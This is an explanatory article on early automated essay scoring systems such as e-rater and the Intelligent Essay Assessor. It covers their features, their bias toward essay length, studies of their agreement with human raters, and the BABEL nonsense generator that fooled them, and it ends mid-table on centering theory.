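Lawrence Rudner's program BETSY takes a similar approach, updating the probability of each score as it checks for each word or phrase. Rudner and Liang (2002), in *Automated Essay Scoring Using Bayes' Theorem*, trained such a scorer on 462 short biology answers. When tested on 80 new answers, it placed about 80% in the correct half of the scale, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

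### What a bag of words leaves out

All of these methods score content largely or entirely from a bag of words. Shuffling an essay's sentences therefore doesn't change its word counts or its content score, just as it wouldn't have changed PEG's grade.

In 2001, Tim McGee, who ran a college writing program, tested the IEA on its public demonstration page. *Taking a Spin on the Intelligent Essay Assessor* describes his three experiments. In the first, he reversed the order of the 13 sentences in a sample essay on the heart that had scored 4 out of 5. The essay now began with blood leaving the left ventricle and worked backward, but all its scores stayed the same. The IEA's style score included a measure of similarity between neighboring sentences, but reversing an essay leaves the same sentences next to each other.

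He then reversed the facts in an essay on the Great Depression that had the top score of 5. Roosevelt became a radical instead of a moderate, the New Deal ended in 1929, and the stock market crashed in 1938. The essay kept its 5 and all its other scores. Swapping two dates doesn't change a bag of words, and LSA tends to give opposites such as "expand" and "diminish" similar vectors because people use them in similar passages. Adding "not" makes little difference, since both LSA and content vector analysis give low weight to words that appear almost everywhere.

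Finally, McGee scrambled an answer about brain damage until it was nonsense. It lost one point for content, perhaps because he had also changed some of the words, but gained one for mechanics, so its overall score stayed at 7 out of 10. These are only three essays, and few students would submit anything like them, but they show that the program could not tell an explanation from the same words in a meaningless order.

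Landauer and his colleagues knew that LSA ignored word order, and the heart experiment was partly a test of how much this mattered. They argued that a reader with enough time could understand most sentences on a narrow subject even if their words were scrambled. They concluded that word order had helped the readers little in judging students' knowledge, since the readers' scores were hardly better than the program's. But the students had all written in a sensible order. Those who knew the right words probably also tended to put them together correctly, so vocabulary alone could rank the essays well. The experiment doesn't show how the readers or the program would have graded a student who knew the terms but confused the process.

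Rudner and Liang tried to add some information about word order by recording pairs of words in which one came before the other, such as "poison" before "fish" in an answer about ecology. Their best accuracy was 80% to 81% whether they used these pairs, single words or two-word phrases. With only 80 test answers, one percentage point is about one answer. For short answers with an expected set of facts, knowing word order apparently did little to improve agreement with human scores.

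Comparing essays with graded ones also puts original work at a disadvantage. Suppose a student writes a brilliant letter arguing that computers have changed how deaf people make friends, and no graded essay uses that example. In content vector analysis, words that appear in none of the graded essays can't raise the letter's similarity to the best ones. The IEA would still find the ten most similar graded essays, but they might be weak matches with mixed grades, and their average would probably fall near the middle of the scale.

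The IEA can flag an essay for a person to read if its nearest neighbors are unusually distant or their grades vary too much. Its developers acknowledge that such an essay could be incoherent or "superbly creative and unique", but the flag doesn't distinguish between the two.

Having enough graded essays reduces the problem. The IEA did as well on children's stories as on any other kind of writing, although the prompt allowed almost any plot. Its developers suggest that the several hundred graded stories included examples of most ways to write a good or bad story.

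### Did early systems ignore content?

Among early systems, PEG ignored content, but the IEA did not. Landauer, Laham and Foltz estimate that the LSA content measure accounted for roughly 70% to 80% of the IEA's ability to predict human grades, and style and mechanics for the rest. Content counted for much less in e-rater, but e-rater and the IEA both compared essays with others on the same prompt, which PEG never did.

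It is less clear how much of the IEA's content score measured content. In the heart study, words unrelated to the heart predicted the readers' scores to a statistically significant degree on their own, though far less well than the relevant words. On the children's stories, the LSA scores correlated at .76 with grades for handwriting, which was not part of the program's input. The IEA's developers attribute this to overlap among students' writing skills, which also helped PEG.

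The criticism is more justified when applied to what an essay claims. Both e-rater's vocabulary features and the IEA could detect whether a student had used the words found in good answers, but neither checked whether the student had made true claims or given reasons that supported the conclusion.

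## What did e-rater count as good organization?

The vocabulary features carried little weight in e-rater's 2006 version. The heaviest features were generally organization and development, which its developers designed to capture an essay's structure. E-rater is therefore the best early system for testing the complaint that automated scoring neglected structure. ETS also published far more about its scorer than its competitors did. Vantage Technologies, for example, did not disclose the roughly 400 features used by its rival system, IntelliMetric. E-rater's scores also mattered to students, since it became part of the scoring for the GRE and for the TOEFL iBT, a test of English for foreign students, according to *Automated Essay Scoring with the E-rater System*.

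### The first version

The first version of e-rater had a different formula for every prompt. *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* (Burstein and Chodorow, 1999) explains that e-rater's developers wanted to measure what scoring guides ask human readers to look for. Although essay length predicts grades well, they left out any direct measure of it because no scoring guide mentions it.

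The program computed about 52 variables (more than 60, by a later account) for each of 270 graded essays on a prompt. A stepwise regression then added variables one at a time, each time taking the one that most improved the prediction of the human grades, and stopped when no remaining variable helped enough. It usually kept 8 to 12. Across the 75 formulas then in use, the most common variables were two vocabulary scores, two measures of words like "would" and "might", and the number of terms such as "for example" and "because".

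Those terms came from a list of cue words, which was also how the program found an essay's organization. "In conclusion" marked a summary and "first" marked a new point, with rules to exclude phrases such as "the first time I went to Europe". The program used these markers to divide the essay into separate arguments and gave each one a score from 1 to 6 for its vocabulary. It then combined the scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of the $n$ arguments:

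$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j a_j + n}{n + 1}$$

If every argument in an essay earns a 4, two arguments give a score of (8 + 2)/3 = 3.33, which rounds to 3, and five give (20 + 5)/6 = 4.17, which rounds to 4. The essay gains a point for having more arguments of the same quality, whether or not they support each other.

Attali and Burstein list several problems with choosing features by regression. A feature could be important in one formula and absent from another, or raise the score on one prompt and lower it on another, even though human readers scored both prompts with the same rubric. Such formulas were also hard to explain to teachers.

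### Ten features and a weighted average

Version 2 replaced the changing selection with ten fixed features, two of them the vocabulary comparisons from content vector analysis. These are the other eight:

| Feature | What the program computes |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics, style | Four separate error rates |
| Vocabulary level | How common the essay's words are, on a published frequency index |
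| Word length | Average number of letters per word |
| Organization | How far the essay falls short of a five-paragraph template |
| Development | Average length of the essay's labeled parts |

The error counts come from Criterion, ETS's online service that gives students feedback on their writing. Its grammar checker first counts pairs of adjacent words and parts of speech in a large collection of edited text. It then searches the student's essay for pairs that are much rarer in that collection than chance would predict, such as, presumably, "these computer". Style errors include repeated words, passive sentences and very long or very short sentences.

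For each of the four kinds of error, the feature is

$$\log\frac{\text{errors} + 1}{\text{words}}$$

Many essays have no errors of a given kind, so their raw error rates are all zero. Adding 1 to the error count separates these essays by length. An error-free essay of 150 words gets log(1/150), the same as a 450-word essay with two errors. Attali and Burstein designed the features to be fairly independent of length, but this one still gives a long error-free essay a better value than a short one.

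Like PEG, e-rater adds up weighted, standardized features. It then rescales the total so that machine scores have the same average and spread as one human reader's. A regression would have produced scores with a narrower spread, which usually agree better with human scores. The developers gave up that advantage because e-rater was often used alongside a human reader, and they wanted both sets of scores to be equally spread out.

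### Labeling the parts of an essay

The organization and development features depend on a program that labels each stretch of text as introductory material, thesis, main point, support or conclusion. The program learned from a large set of essays that people had labeled by hand.

An earlier classifier, built only to find thesis statements, shows how this kind of learning can work. It used a sentence's position, words that are common in thesis statements, and an automatic analysis of how the sentences relate, for example whether one elaborates on another. It combined this evidence by Bayes' theorem. Suppose one sentence in 15 is a thesis statement, so the odds are 1 to 14. Suppose also that 40% of thesis statements end the first paragraph, compared with 5% of other sentences, and that 50% contain "should", compared with 20% of others. If the two clues are independent, a sentence with both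 has odds of

$$\frac{1}{14} \times \frac{0.40}{0.05} \times \frac{0.50}{0.20} = 1.43$$

or a probability of about 59%. The analysis of relations between sentences came closest to judging connection, but it served only to identify the thesis.

Attali and Burstein print a labeled essay in which a student who grew up in Korea argues that people should choose their own careers. The first paragraph has introductory material and a thesis. The second has a main point, that successful people found work they enjoyed, and then a sentence labeled irrelevant. In the third, the main point is that parents often push children toward careers the children don't want, and the support is the example of a doctor who disliked the job and became a teacher. The conclusion is one sentence.

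### The five-paragraph template

The organization feature compares these labels with a template of an introductory paragraph, three body paragraphs that each pair a main point with a supporting idea, and a concluding paragraph. An essay loses credit for each missing part and gains none for main points beyond the third. Attali and Burstein don't give the exact arithmetic, but if the introduction counts as one part, the template has eight. The career essay has an introduction, two main points, one support and a conclusion, which is five of the eight parts.

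Here is how four outlines for a letter about the effects of computers would do, if each letter ran to 240 words:

| Outline | Parts matched, out of 8 | Average words per part |
|---|---|---|
| Three reasons, each with a fitting example | 8 | 30 |
| The same three reasons, with the examples swapped around | 8 | 30 |
| Five reasons, each with an example | 8 | 20 |
| Two reasons, each with one carefully argued support | 6 | 40 |

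In the second outline, the student might write that computers help with schoolwork and then support this with the example of a grandmother who makes video calls. That would baffle a reader. But the example still follows a main point and is worded as an example, so the program would probably still label it as support, and neither feature would change. The last outline may well be the best letter, yet it loses credit on organization because it lacks a third reason. It recovers some credit through development, which rewards longer parts regardless of their content.

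The template was reasonable for short persuasive and informative essays, which usually need a thesis, several supported points and a conclusion. Leaving out evidence or never stating a position is a real structural problem, and e-rater could detect it, whereas PEG could only count paragraphs. However, e-rater could not detect whether the evidence was relevant to the point it accompanied.

### How well the features predicted grades

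Attali and Burstein tested version 2 of e-rater on more than 25,000 essays, written on 64 prompts by American students in grades 6 to 12 and people taking the GMAT or the TOEFL. Two trained readers scored each essay from 1 to 6. The researchers set e-rater's weights using the first reader's scores and compared its scores with the second reader's.

E-rater agreed with the second reader at least as well as the first reader did in every testing program except the GMAT argument task. A single formula for all the prompts in a program did as well as a separate formula for each prompt, and so did a formula without the two vocabulary features. E-rater therefore needed almost no information about an essay's topic to agree with human readers.

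The GMAT argument task asks people to criticize the reasoning and evidence in a flawed argument, so their success depends heavily on content. Even so, features unrelated to the prompt carried more than 70% of the weight. Attali and Burstein suggest that once a program measures structure well, the specific words in an essay add little. That may be true of agreement with readers, but this was also the only task where e-rater did worse than the readers.

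The researchers' strongest result comes from nearly 2,000 students who each wrote two essays on different prompts. E-rater was about as consistent across the two essays as the average of two human readers. Its scores correlated at .59, and the human averages at .58. After a correction for unreliability, the correlation between human and machine scores across different essays was .97, and the researchers concluded that the two measure virtually the same thing.

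A figure they cite for comparison weakens that conclusion. In a 1979 study of 234 students, scores on a multiple-choice test of written English had a corrected correlation of .90 with scores on writing tasks. The multiple-choice test contained no essay, so it could not have measured how students organize one. Good writers tend to do well on all of these measures. A correlation of .97 is therefore strong evidence that e-rater ranked students much as human readers did, but weak evidence that it responded to the same qualities in their essays.

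### What writing experts would have rewarded

Attali and Burstein argued that ten understandable features would let experts set the weights themselves. In *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007) tested this claim on essays by 1,255 eighth graders, who each answered one informative and one persuasive prompt for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government survey of student achievement. They used a slightly earlier version of e-rater with 12 features, including total essay length. ETS had fixed the weight of essay length at 30%.

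Two committees, each with five teachers, state education officials and academics, divided 100 points among five dimensions of writing. They did this first in the abstract. Then they learned which features e-rater used for each dimension and revised their weights. Committee 1 also saw the weights that the regression had produced, and committee 2 did not. These are the results for the informative essay:

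| Dimension | Committee 1: first, final | Committee 2: first, final | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 13, 25 | 16, 23 | 43 |
| Organization and development | 37, 24 | 36, 29 | 14 |
| Vocabulary specific to the prompt | 28, 19 | 35, 40 | 6 |
| Word complexity | 11, 13 | 9, 6 | 8 |
| Essay length | 11, 19 | 4, 2 | 30 |

Before they knew how e-rater worked, the committees agreed closely, and both wanted organization and development to count most. Both lowered that weight once they had seen the features. They objected that e-rater accepted only the five-paragraph model and seemed to take no explicit account of cohesion, which the rubrics implied by mentioning transitions. *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Bennett and Ben-Simon, 2005), a longer account of the same study, lists paragraphing, coherence, cohesion and focus as the qualities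 that writing specialists commonly place under organization. Of these, e-rater's template comes closest to paragraphing.

The statistical weight of 14% for organization and development (9% for the persuasive essay) seems to contradict Attali and Burstein, who found that these features had the largest weights. The difference is probably because the version with 12 features already included essay length. In that version, organization was the number of labeled parts and development was their average length, so multiplying them gives roughly the essay's word count. The two features therefore add less to a formula that already includes length. When ETS dropped length from the feature set, organization and development could supply much of the information it had provided.

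The committees' weights were then put to the test on the essays that the researchers had not used for training. The first two columns of figures below show correlations with the average of two human readers, and the last two show correlations with the number of words:

| Source of weights | Readers, informative | Readers, persuasive | Length, informative | Length, persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
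| Regression | .73 | .75 | .81 | .84 |
| Committee 1 | .74 | .75 | .87 | .87 |
| Committee 2 | .67 | .70 | .73 | .76 |

Committee 1's scores correlated with human readers' scores as well as the regression's did, but agreed with them exactly 3 to 7 percentage points less often. Committee 2, which had relied most on its own judgment, did worse on both measures. Ben-Simon and Bennett suggest starting from the statistical weights and letting experts adjust them only moderately.

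Committee 1 cut the weight on essay length from 30% to 19%, yet the scores from its weights correlated more strongly with length than the regression's did. Ben-Simon and Bennett attribute this to the extra weight on organization and development. The experts intended that weight to reward structure, but it rewarded longer essays. A single human reader's scores correlated with length at only .57 and .66.

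For each committee, the researchers also picked out 60 essays per prompt on which the committee's version of e-rater and a human reader differed by at least two points. The experts saw both scores without knowing which was which, and could choose one or give their own. In three of the four sets, their verdicts were much closer to the human scores than to the scores their own weights produced. For committee 2, the correlations were .80 and .86 with the human reader, against .28 and .36 with the program. The low correlations are partly a result of selecting essays on which the scores differed, but that selection did not require the experts to side with the human reader. Their most common reasons were content and organization, and their comments included "list-like" and "poorly organized". In some cases, e-rater had given the higher score to an essay that merely restated the prompt.

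The choice of weights still affected how much length mattered. Attali (2007), in *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, gave every feature the same weight and found that the scores were just as reliable but correlated significantly less with length. But reweighting could not make e-rater reward a well-connected argument, because none of its features measured connection. ETS researchers had begun to work on that separately. Higgins, Burstein and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluating Multiple Aspects of Coherence in Student Essays*, used the same labels for theses and other parts as a starting point for detecting breaks in coherence.

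## How much of the agreement came from length, and could the programs be fooled?

E-rater's developers knew that agreement with human readers could be misleading. Attali and Burstein cite a common finding that the simplest possible scoring program, which looks only at an essay's length, agrees with readers almost as well as readers agree with each other. "Clearly, such a system is not valid," they write.

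This kind of criticism is one of three general objections that Page and a colleague, Petersen, listed in 1995. They called it the construct objection, which is that what a computer measures isn't what matters in an essay. The humanistic objection is that people should reject a computer's judgment outright, because a computer will never understand or appreciate an essay as a person does. The defensive objection is that a program may grade sincere essays well but will miss the tricks of playful or hostile students. The humanistic objection is hard to settle by experiment, but researchers have tested the other two.

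### A formula that only counts words

Chodorow and Burstein (2004), in *Beyond Essay Length*, studied how far length explained the scores on essays from the TOEFL. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, credit them with the finding that the number of words and its square together explained 53% of the variance in human ratings. For an essay of $w$ words, such a formula has the form

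$$\text{score} = a + bw + cw^2$$

The squared term lets each extra word add less to the score as an essay gets longer. Suppose that $a$ is 0.5, $b$ is 0.015 and $c$ is −0.000015. A 100-word essay then scores 1.85, a 200-word essay 2.90, a 300-word essay 3.65 and a 400-word essay 4.10. The second hundred words add about a point, and the fourth hundred add less than half a point.

Explaining 53% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of √0.53, or 0.73. That is above the usual threshold of 0.70 for practical use, so a formula can meet the threshold using only an essay's length.

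Leaving length out of a program's features doesn't stop its scores from depending on length. The first e-rater had no direct measure of length, but Chodorow and Burstein found that a 1999 version explained little of the variation in human scores beyond what length could predict, evidently because its other features carried much the same information. A 2001 version did significantly better because it relied more on topical content and on the complexity and variety of the vocabulary.

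E-rater's later features for organization and development were also closely tied to length. According to Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, two ETS researchers, Attali and Powers, found in 2008 that both features correlated so strongly with the number of words that a word count could replace them. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2008 study by Shermis and colleagues in which content accounted for only 1% to 6% of the variance in Criterion's scores.

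### Do human raters reward length too?

Human graders reward length, so a program that learns from their grades will too. In most of the studies that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite from an earlier review, length correlated with human scores at between .50 and .70. On the essay section of the SAT, an American college entrance test, word count explained 39% of the variance in scores. The researchers who found this defended the link on the grounds that a student needs a certain amount of space to develop an argument.

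One study of primary school writing gives some support to that defense. Length correlated at .62 with ratings of how well the children conveyed meaning, but at only .09 with ratings of their grammar and spelling.

Perelman, who directed writing programs at MIT, blames the type of test. He compared how much of the variance in scores length explained when students had different amounts of time:

| Time allowed | Variance in scores explained by length |
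|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40% to 60% |
| 1 hour | about 20% |
| 72 hours | 10% or less |

Length explained only 1.7% of the variation in scores in a set of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words. Perelman argues that when students have a few minutes to write about something they have hardly considered, their scores mostly reflect how much they can write. These figures come from different tests and students, so time may not be the only cause of the difference. A word limit also makes essays more similar in length, which lowers the correlation between length and score whatever the graders value. Still, his explanation is plausible, and most of the essays used to develop scoring programs came from short timed tests.

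Fleckenstein and colleagues tried to separate the value of length from a bias toward it. They first analyzed 2,389 essays that students in Germany and Switzerland had written for a 30-minute TOEFL task and that ETS's trained raters had scored. Length still predicted the scores after the researchers controlled for the students' English grades, reading and listening skills, and confidence in their writing.

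In the second study, 84 trainee teachers used the same rubric to rate some of these essays. The researchers selected essays so that longer ones had no higher professional scores than shorter ones. The trainees gave length less credit than the professional raters had. Either the professionals gave length too much credit or the trainees missed some of the development in the longer essays, and the experiment can't show which. Experience doesn't appear to reduce the effect, since two earlier comparisons found a slightly stronger link between length and scores among experienced raters than among novices.

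Writing teachers were not always careful readers either. Haswell admits that they were trying to grade in "machinelike ways" long before they had computers, and says they spent an average of about seven minutes a page commenting on student work.

However, programs can put more weight on length than the human readers they are modeled on. In Ben-Simon and Bennett's study, e-rater's scores followed length more closely than a single reader's did. Random error in one reader's scores explains part of this gap. If two readers' scores correlated at .70, correcting for the error would raise the human correlations with length to about .68 and .79 on the two prompts, still below e-rater's .81 and .84.

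### The 2012 contest

In April 2012, newspapers reported that computers could grade essays as well as people. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation sponsored the ASAP competition, which had two parts. In the first, a private demonstration, nine existing systems graded the same essays. Education Week (2012) reported that their developers included ETS, Pearson and Vantage. In the second, a public contest, about 140 contestants competed for $100,000, according to Getting Smart's *Better Tests, More Writing, Deeper Learning*.

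Mark Shermis, dean of education at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner analyzed the private demonstration. Six states had supplied 22,029 essays on eight prompts, with human scores. The developers trained their systems on about 60% of the essays, the portion that became the public ASAP corpus. Shermis and Hamner compared the systems' scores with human ones on 4,343 others. They concluded that automated systems could produce scores similar to those of humans, and the university's press release called the two "virtually identical" in accuracy.

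Perelman objected that the study compared the two human raters with each other, but compared each program with a "resolved" score that combined the raters' two scores. On prompts 3 to 6, the four that asked about a text, the resolved score was the higher of the two.

This rule raises a program's measured agreement. Suppose an essay is exactly on the border between a 3 and a 4, so each rater is equally likely to give either. The possible pairs of scores are 3-3, 3-4, 4-3 and 4-4. The raters match in two of the four pairs, or 50%. The higher score is 4 in three of the four pairs, so a program that always gives such essays a 4 matches the resolved score 75% of the time. It would match a single rater only 50% of the time, as a second rater would.

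The averages show what happened on these prompts:

| Prompt | Two raters' average | Average resolved score | Range of averages across the programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.76 | 1.90 | 1.84–1.95 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.51 | 1.34–1.57 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 2.51 | 2.44–2.54 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 2.75 | 2.54–2.83 |

The programs' average scores were mostly close to the resolved scores and above the raters' own, presumably because the programs were trained on the resolved scores, which were higher.

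Prompts 1, 7 and 8 mostly used the sum of the raters' scores. A sum contains proportionately less random error than either score alone, so it is also easier to predict. The comparison was fairest on prompt 2, because its resolved score was just the first rater's. The human raters had a higher QWK than the programs on both of that prompt's scores. They also did better on prompts 3 and 4, despite the rule that favored machines, while the programs did better on the other five. The study therefore gives little support to the claim that the programs matched human raters.

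Perelman also doubted that half of the material tested writing at all, because the rubrics for prompts 3 to 6 graded how well students understood the text. For the prompt on docking airships, the scoring notes listed the obstacles a student could mention. Perelman, whose only programming class was in FORTRAN in 1967, thought he could write a program to score these answers by searching for key phrases and their synonyms. A project manager defended the short answers, saying that the team had spent three months asking every state for longer essays and that the states themselves counted these pieces as essays.

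Perelman returned to the subject in a 2014 article, *When "the state of the art" is counting words*, whose title refers to the charge that the programs mainly counted words. He received support from inside the industry on the narrower question of accuracy. *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, his report for an Australian teachers' union, cites Bennett and Zhang's 2016 analysis of the 2012 results, which in his account refutes the claim that the programs were as reliable as human readers. Bennett held a research chair at ETS, which had entered its own system in the demonstration. Australia had planned to introduce automated scoring in its national writing tests by 2020 but postponed it indefinitely.

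### Writing to trick the program

ETS ran an early test of the defensive objection, reported in *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001). Specialists in writing, language technology and related fields wrote essays that they expected e-rater to score too high or too low, and human experts graded the same essays. The specialists were better at getting undeserved high scores than undeserved low ones. They got high scores by repeating the same paragraphs, and also by using varied sentence structures, sophisticated words, and phrases that signal an argument. ETS later added flags for such essays to e-rater, according to *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a short summary of the research.

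Small changes to real essays had less effect. In a 2014 study, Bejar and colleagues at ETS replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, and that a coached student could change many more.

Perelman tested a far more extreme version with three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman. In 2014, after four weekly meetings, they had a program called the BABEL Generator (Basic Automatic BS Essay Language), which turns one to three keywords into a nonsense essay. One essay includes the question "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" The team could get access to four scoring programs, including e-rater and a classroom version of Vantage's IntelliMetric, and all four gave the nonsense high scores. Pearson refused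 Perelman access to the Intelligent Essay Assessor, so the team couldn't test BABEL on it.

Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, describes the fullest test. He submitted BABEL essays to an ETS website where people pay to practice for the GRE, and e-rater scored 38 of them from 1 to 6. None got less than a 4. Perelman, in *BABEL Generator*, lists every score with its word count, and grouping them by length gives this pattern:

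| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600–949 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 950–999 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

The table comes close to isolating the effect of length, because the same program wrote every essay and all of them were meaningless. Length doesn't fully explain the scores, though, since even the short essays got at least a 4, presumably for their long, rare words and lack of spelling errors. The longest essays also had more paragraphs, because Perelman made them by interleaving paragraphs from two shorter ones.

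The website's automatic comments included praise for a "well-organized analysis, connecting ideas logically", which repeats the GRE rubric's language about coherence. The essays have no coherence, but they do have some cohesion. They contain questions followed by announced replies, words such as "additionally", and repeated mentions of the keyword.

### What ETS's filter detects

ETS responded with a filter, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018). For that paper, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 prompts from five examination tasks. A 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and its warnings flagged none of them. A 2016 version, which had a new feature for discourse coherence, lowered many scores to 3 on some tasks but still scored the essays much higher than they deserved.

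The researchers then trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, to distinguish the nonsense essays from real essays to which e-rater had given similar scores. It used the same features that e-rater uses for grading and made no mistakes on 41,260 essays it had not seen. When the researchers ran it on 434,656 real examination essays, it flagged 90. Human readers had judged 58 of these unscorable, given 31 the lowest score of 1, and given one a 2.

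The same features could produce both a high grade and a perfect detector because the grading formula and the classifier use them differently. The formula adds up weighted features, so rarer words generally mean a higher score, while the classifier can learn that words this rare don't occur in real essays. Cahill and colleagues compared nonsense and real essays with a statistic that is 0 when a feature has the same distribution in both groups and 1 when its values don't overlap at all. It was 1.00 for vocabulary sophistication on every task and at least 0.97 for word length. For discourse coherence it was between 0.22 and 0.88, and the lowest figure was for the task of analyzing an argument, where the two groups overlapped heavily. The filter therefore recognizes BABEL mainly by its peculiar vocabulary, and it might well miss nonsense written in ordinary words.

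The researchers also tried a more general approach, measuring how closely related an essay's words were in meaning. They averaged the cosine between every pair of content words, using word vectors learned from 100 billion words of news text. On the TOEFL-style opinion task, BABEL essays averaged 0.093 and real essays 0.132, with very little overlap. On a task that asked students to compare two sources, BABEL essays averaged 0.093 and real essays 0.103, with considerable overlap. Like a bag of words, this measure ignores word order, so it can't detect familiar words in a meaningless arrangement.

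Perelman called the filter a solution in search of a problem, since no student could use BABEL in an examination. He had built BABEL to show that e-rater doesn't respond to meaning. He thought students could still learn the same tricks, such as padding sentences and memorizing rare words. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that an essay with a few nonsensical passages among reasonable ones may be harder to identify than a BABEL essay.

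### What a human reader catches

BABEL's scores came from a practice website with no human reader. On the real GRE, according to ETS in 2020, a trained reader and e-rater both scored each essay. If the two scores were close, the final score was their average. If not, a second person read the essay, and the final score was the average of the two human scores. A reader would give a BABEL essay a very low score, so e-rater's 6 would not count.

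This procedure protects better against nonsense essays than against slightly inflated scores. For example, a student might pad a thin essay that the reader gives a 3 and e-rater gives a 4. If a one-point difference counts as close agreement, the final score is 3.5 and nobody rereads the essay.

Coaching may already produce differences of this kind. In a 2012 study of the GRE, ETS researchers found that e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. They suggested, as one explanation, that coaching schools there have students memorize long passages. A human reader may notice that such a passage is somewhat off topic, but e-rater would reward its grammar and structure.

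Students can memorize connectives as well. In 1983, Kenneth Bruffee described a batch of Brooklyn College placement essays that repeated "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order in paragraph after paragraph. The readers noticed the pattern immediately, but a program that counted connectives would have added three to its total for every paragraph.

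## How can a program measure whether an essay hangs together?

Counting connectives cannot distinguish Bruffee's formulaic placement essays from a real argument, so researchers looked for measures that depend on what the sentences are about. Most of these check whether neighboring sentences mention the same people and things. Here is a four-sentence passage from an imaginary letter about computers, with two possible endings:

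| Sentence | Wandering version | Focused version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rosa bought a computer. | Rosa bought a computer. |
| 2 | She uses the computer to call her sister. | She uses the computer to call her sister. |
| 3 | A new doctor is treating the sister. | She is too ill to visit her sister. |
| 4 | The hospital hired the doctor. | She now sees her sister daily. |

Both versions have cohesion, since every sentence repeats a noun from the one before. Only the focused version supports the claim that computers help people. The wandering version stops mentioning the computer after two sentences and ends by discussing a hospital's staffing.

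### Comparing each sentence with the next

Latent semantic analysis (LSA) can compare the sentences of one essay with each other as easily as it compares whole essays. Foltz, Kintsch and Landauer (1998), in *The measurement of textual coherence with latent semantic analysis*, set out the method. The program computes a vector for each sentence, takes the cosine between each sentence and the next, and averages the results. Yannakoudakis and Briscoe (2012), in *Modeling coherence in ESOL learner texts*, write the average for a text $T$ with $n$ sentences as

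$$\mathrm{coherence}(T) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \mathrm{sim}(s_i, s_{i+1})}{n-1}$$

A simplified calculation counts shared content words. Sentence 2 has four content words ("uses", "computer", "call" and "sister"), and so does sentence 3 of the wandering version ("new", "doctor", "treating" and "sister"). They share one word, so the cosine is 1/(√4 × √4) = 0.25. The averages for the whole passage are nearly the same, 0.28 for the wandering version and 0.30 for the focused one. A passage that repeated one sentence four times would get the highest possible average, 1. LSA would also treat "doctor" and "hospital" as related, so it might well score the wandering version higher.

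The measure therefore captures a kind of lexical cohesion. Whether it also predicts how well readers understand a text is a separate matter, and the early evidence was encouraging. Foltz (1996), in *Latent semantic analysis for text-based research*, describes a test on four versions of a text about heart disease. Other researchers had made the links between sentences weak or strong, and had done the same for the links between paragraphs:

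| Version | Average cosine, LSA | Average cosine, shared words only |
|---|---|---|
| Weak links throughout | .177 | .155 |
| Strong links between paragraphs only | .205 | .150 |
| Strong links between sentences only | .210 | .152 |
| Strong links throughout | .242 | .162 |

The LSA averages accounted for 85% of the variation in readers' average comprehension of the four texts, and the shared-word averages for at most 10%. But there were only four data points. The researchers had also strengthened the links between sentences partly by replacing pronouns with nouns, which was bound to affect the measure because a noun changes an LSA vector much more than a pronoun does. *Using Latent Semantic Analysis to Measure Coherence* (2010) points out that researchers mostly used such techniques on texts whose coherence someone had manipulated, and hardly ever on writing produced in natural conditions.

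Higgins and colleagues did use student essays, 989 of them. They argued that comparing neighbors is too narrow, because a sentence has to fit the thesis and the question as well as the sentence before it. Two annotators marked whether each sentence was related to the prompt and to the thesis (or, for a supporting sentence, to its main point). The program then measured each sentence's similarity to these parts with a technique much like LSA, and a classifier learned to reproduce the annotators' judgments:

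| Judgment | Accuracy if every sentence counts as related | Accuracy of the program | Share of unrelated sentences it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the prompt | 67.5% | 74.0% | 41% |
| Related to the thesis or main point | 70.2% | 74.1% | 22% |

The program missed nearly four in five of the sentences that didn't fit the thesis or main point, even though people had already labeled the parts of each essay for it. Higgins and colleagues attribute some of its failures to catch off-prompt sentences to the similarity measure, which ignores word order. Students often use the question's vocabulary without addressing the question. Pronouns can also make a sentence that fits look unrelated. For example, "This is shown by my argument" has almost no content words, so its similarity to everything else is low even when it fits. To help the classifier with such cases, the researchers added a feature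 that records whether a sentence contains a pronoun.

They didn't test whether these judgments would improve e-rater's scores, but the annotators' marks suggest that the gain would have been small. In essays with the lowest grades, 1 and 2, 71.2% of sentences fitted the thesis or main point, compared with 70.9% in essays with the highest grades, 5 and 6. By contrast, the share of sentences without serious technical errors rose from 61% to 93%.

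SAGE, the system Zupanc presents in *Semantics-based automated essay evaluation*, represents successive parts of an essay as points in a semantic space and measures how much they vary across the whole essay. This measure could detect a drift from computers to hospitals, but it could also respond to a legitimate change of subject. SAGE also uses automated logical reasoning to look for statements that contradict each other. Zupanc reports that SAGE grades significantly more accurately than other leading systems by combining coherence measures, consistency checks and ordinary language features.

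### Following the center of attention

Centering theory, which the linguists and computer scientists Grosz, Joshi and Weinstein developed, explains why a passage that keeps returning to one person reads more smoothly than one that jumps between people and things. For each sentence, a program lists the entities mentioned and ranks them by grammatical role: subject, then indirect object, then object, then the rest. The top entity is the preferred center, the one that readers expect the next sentence to be about. The program also finds the backward-looking center, which is the highest-ranked entity of the previous sentence that appears again in this one. Comparing the two gives four kinds of transition, from smoothest to roughest:

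| Transition | Backward-looking center | Is it also the preferred center? |
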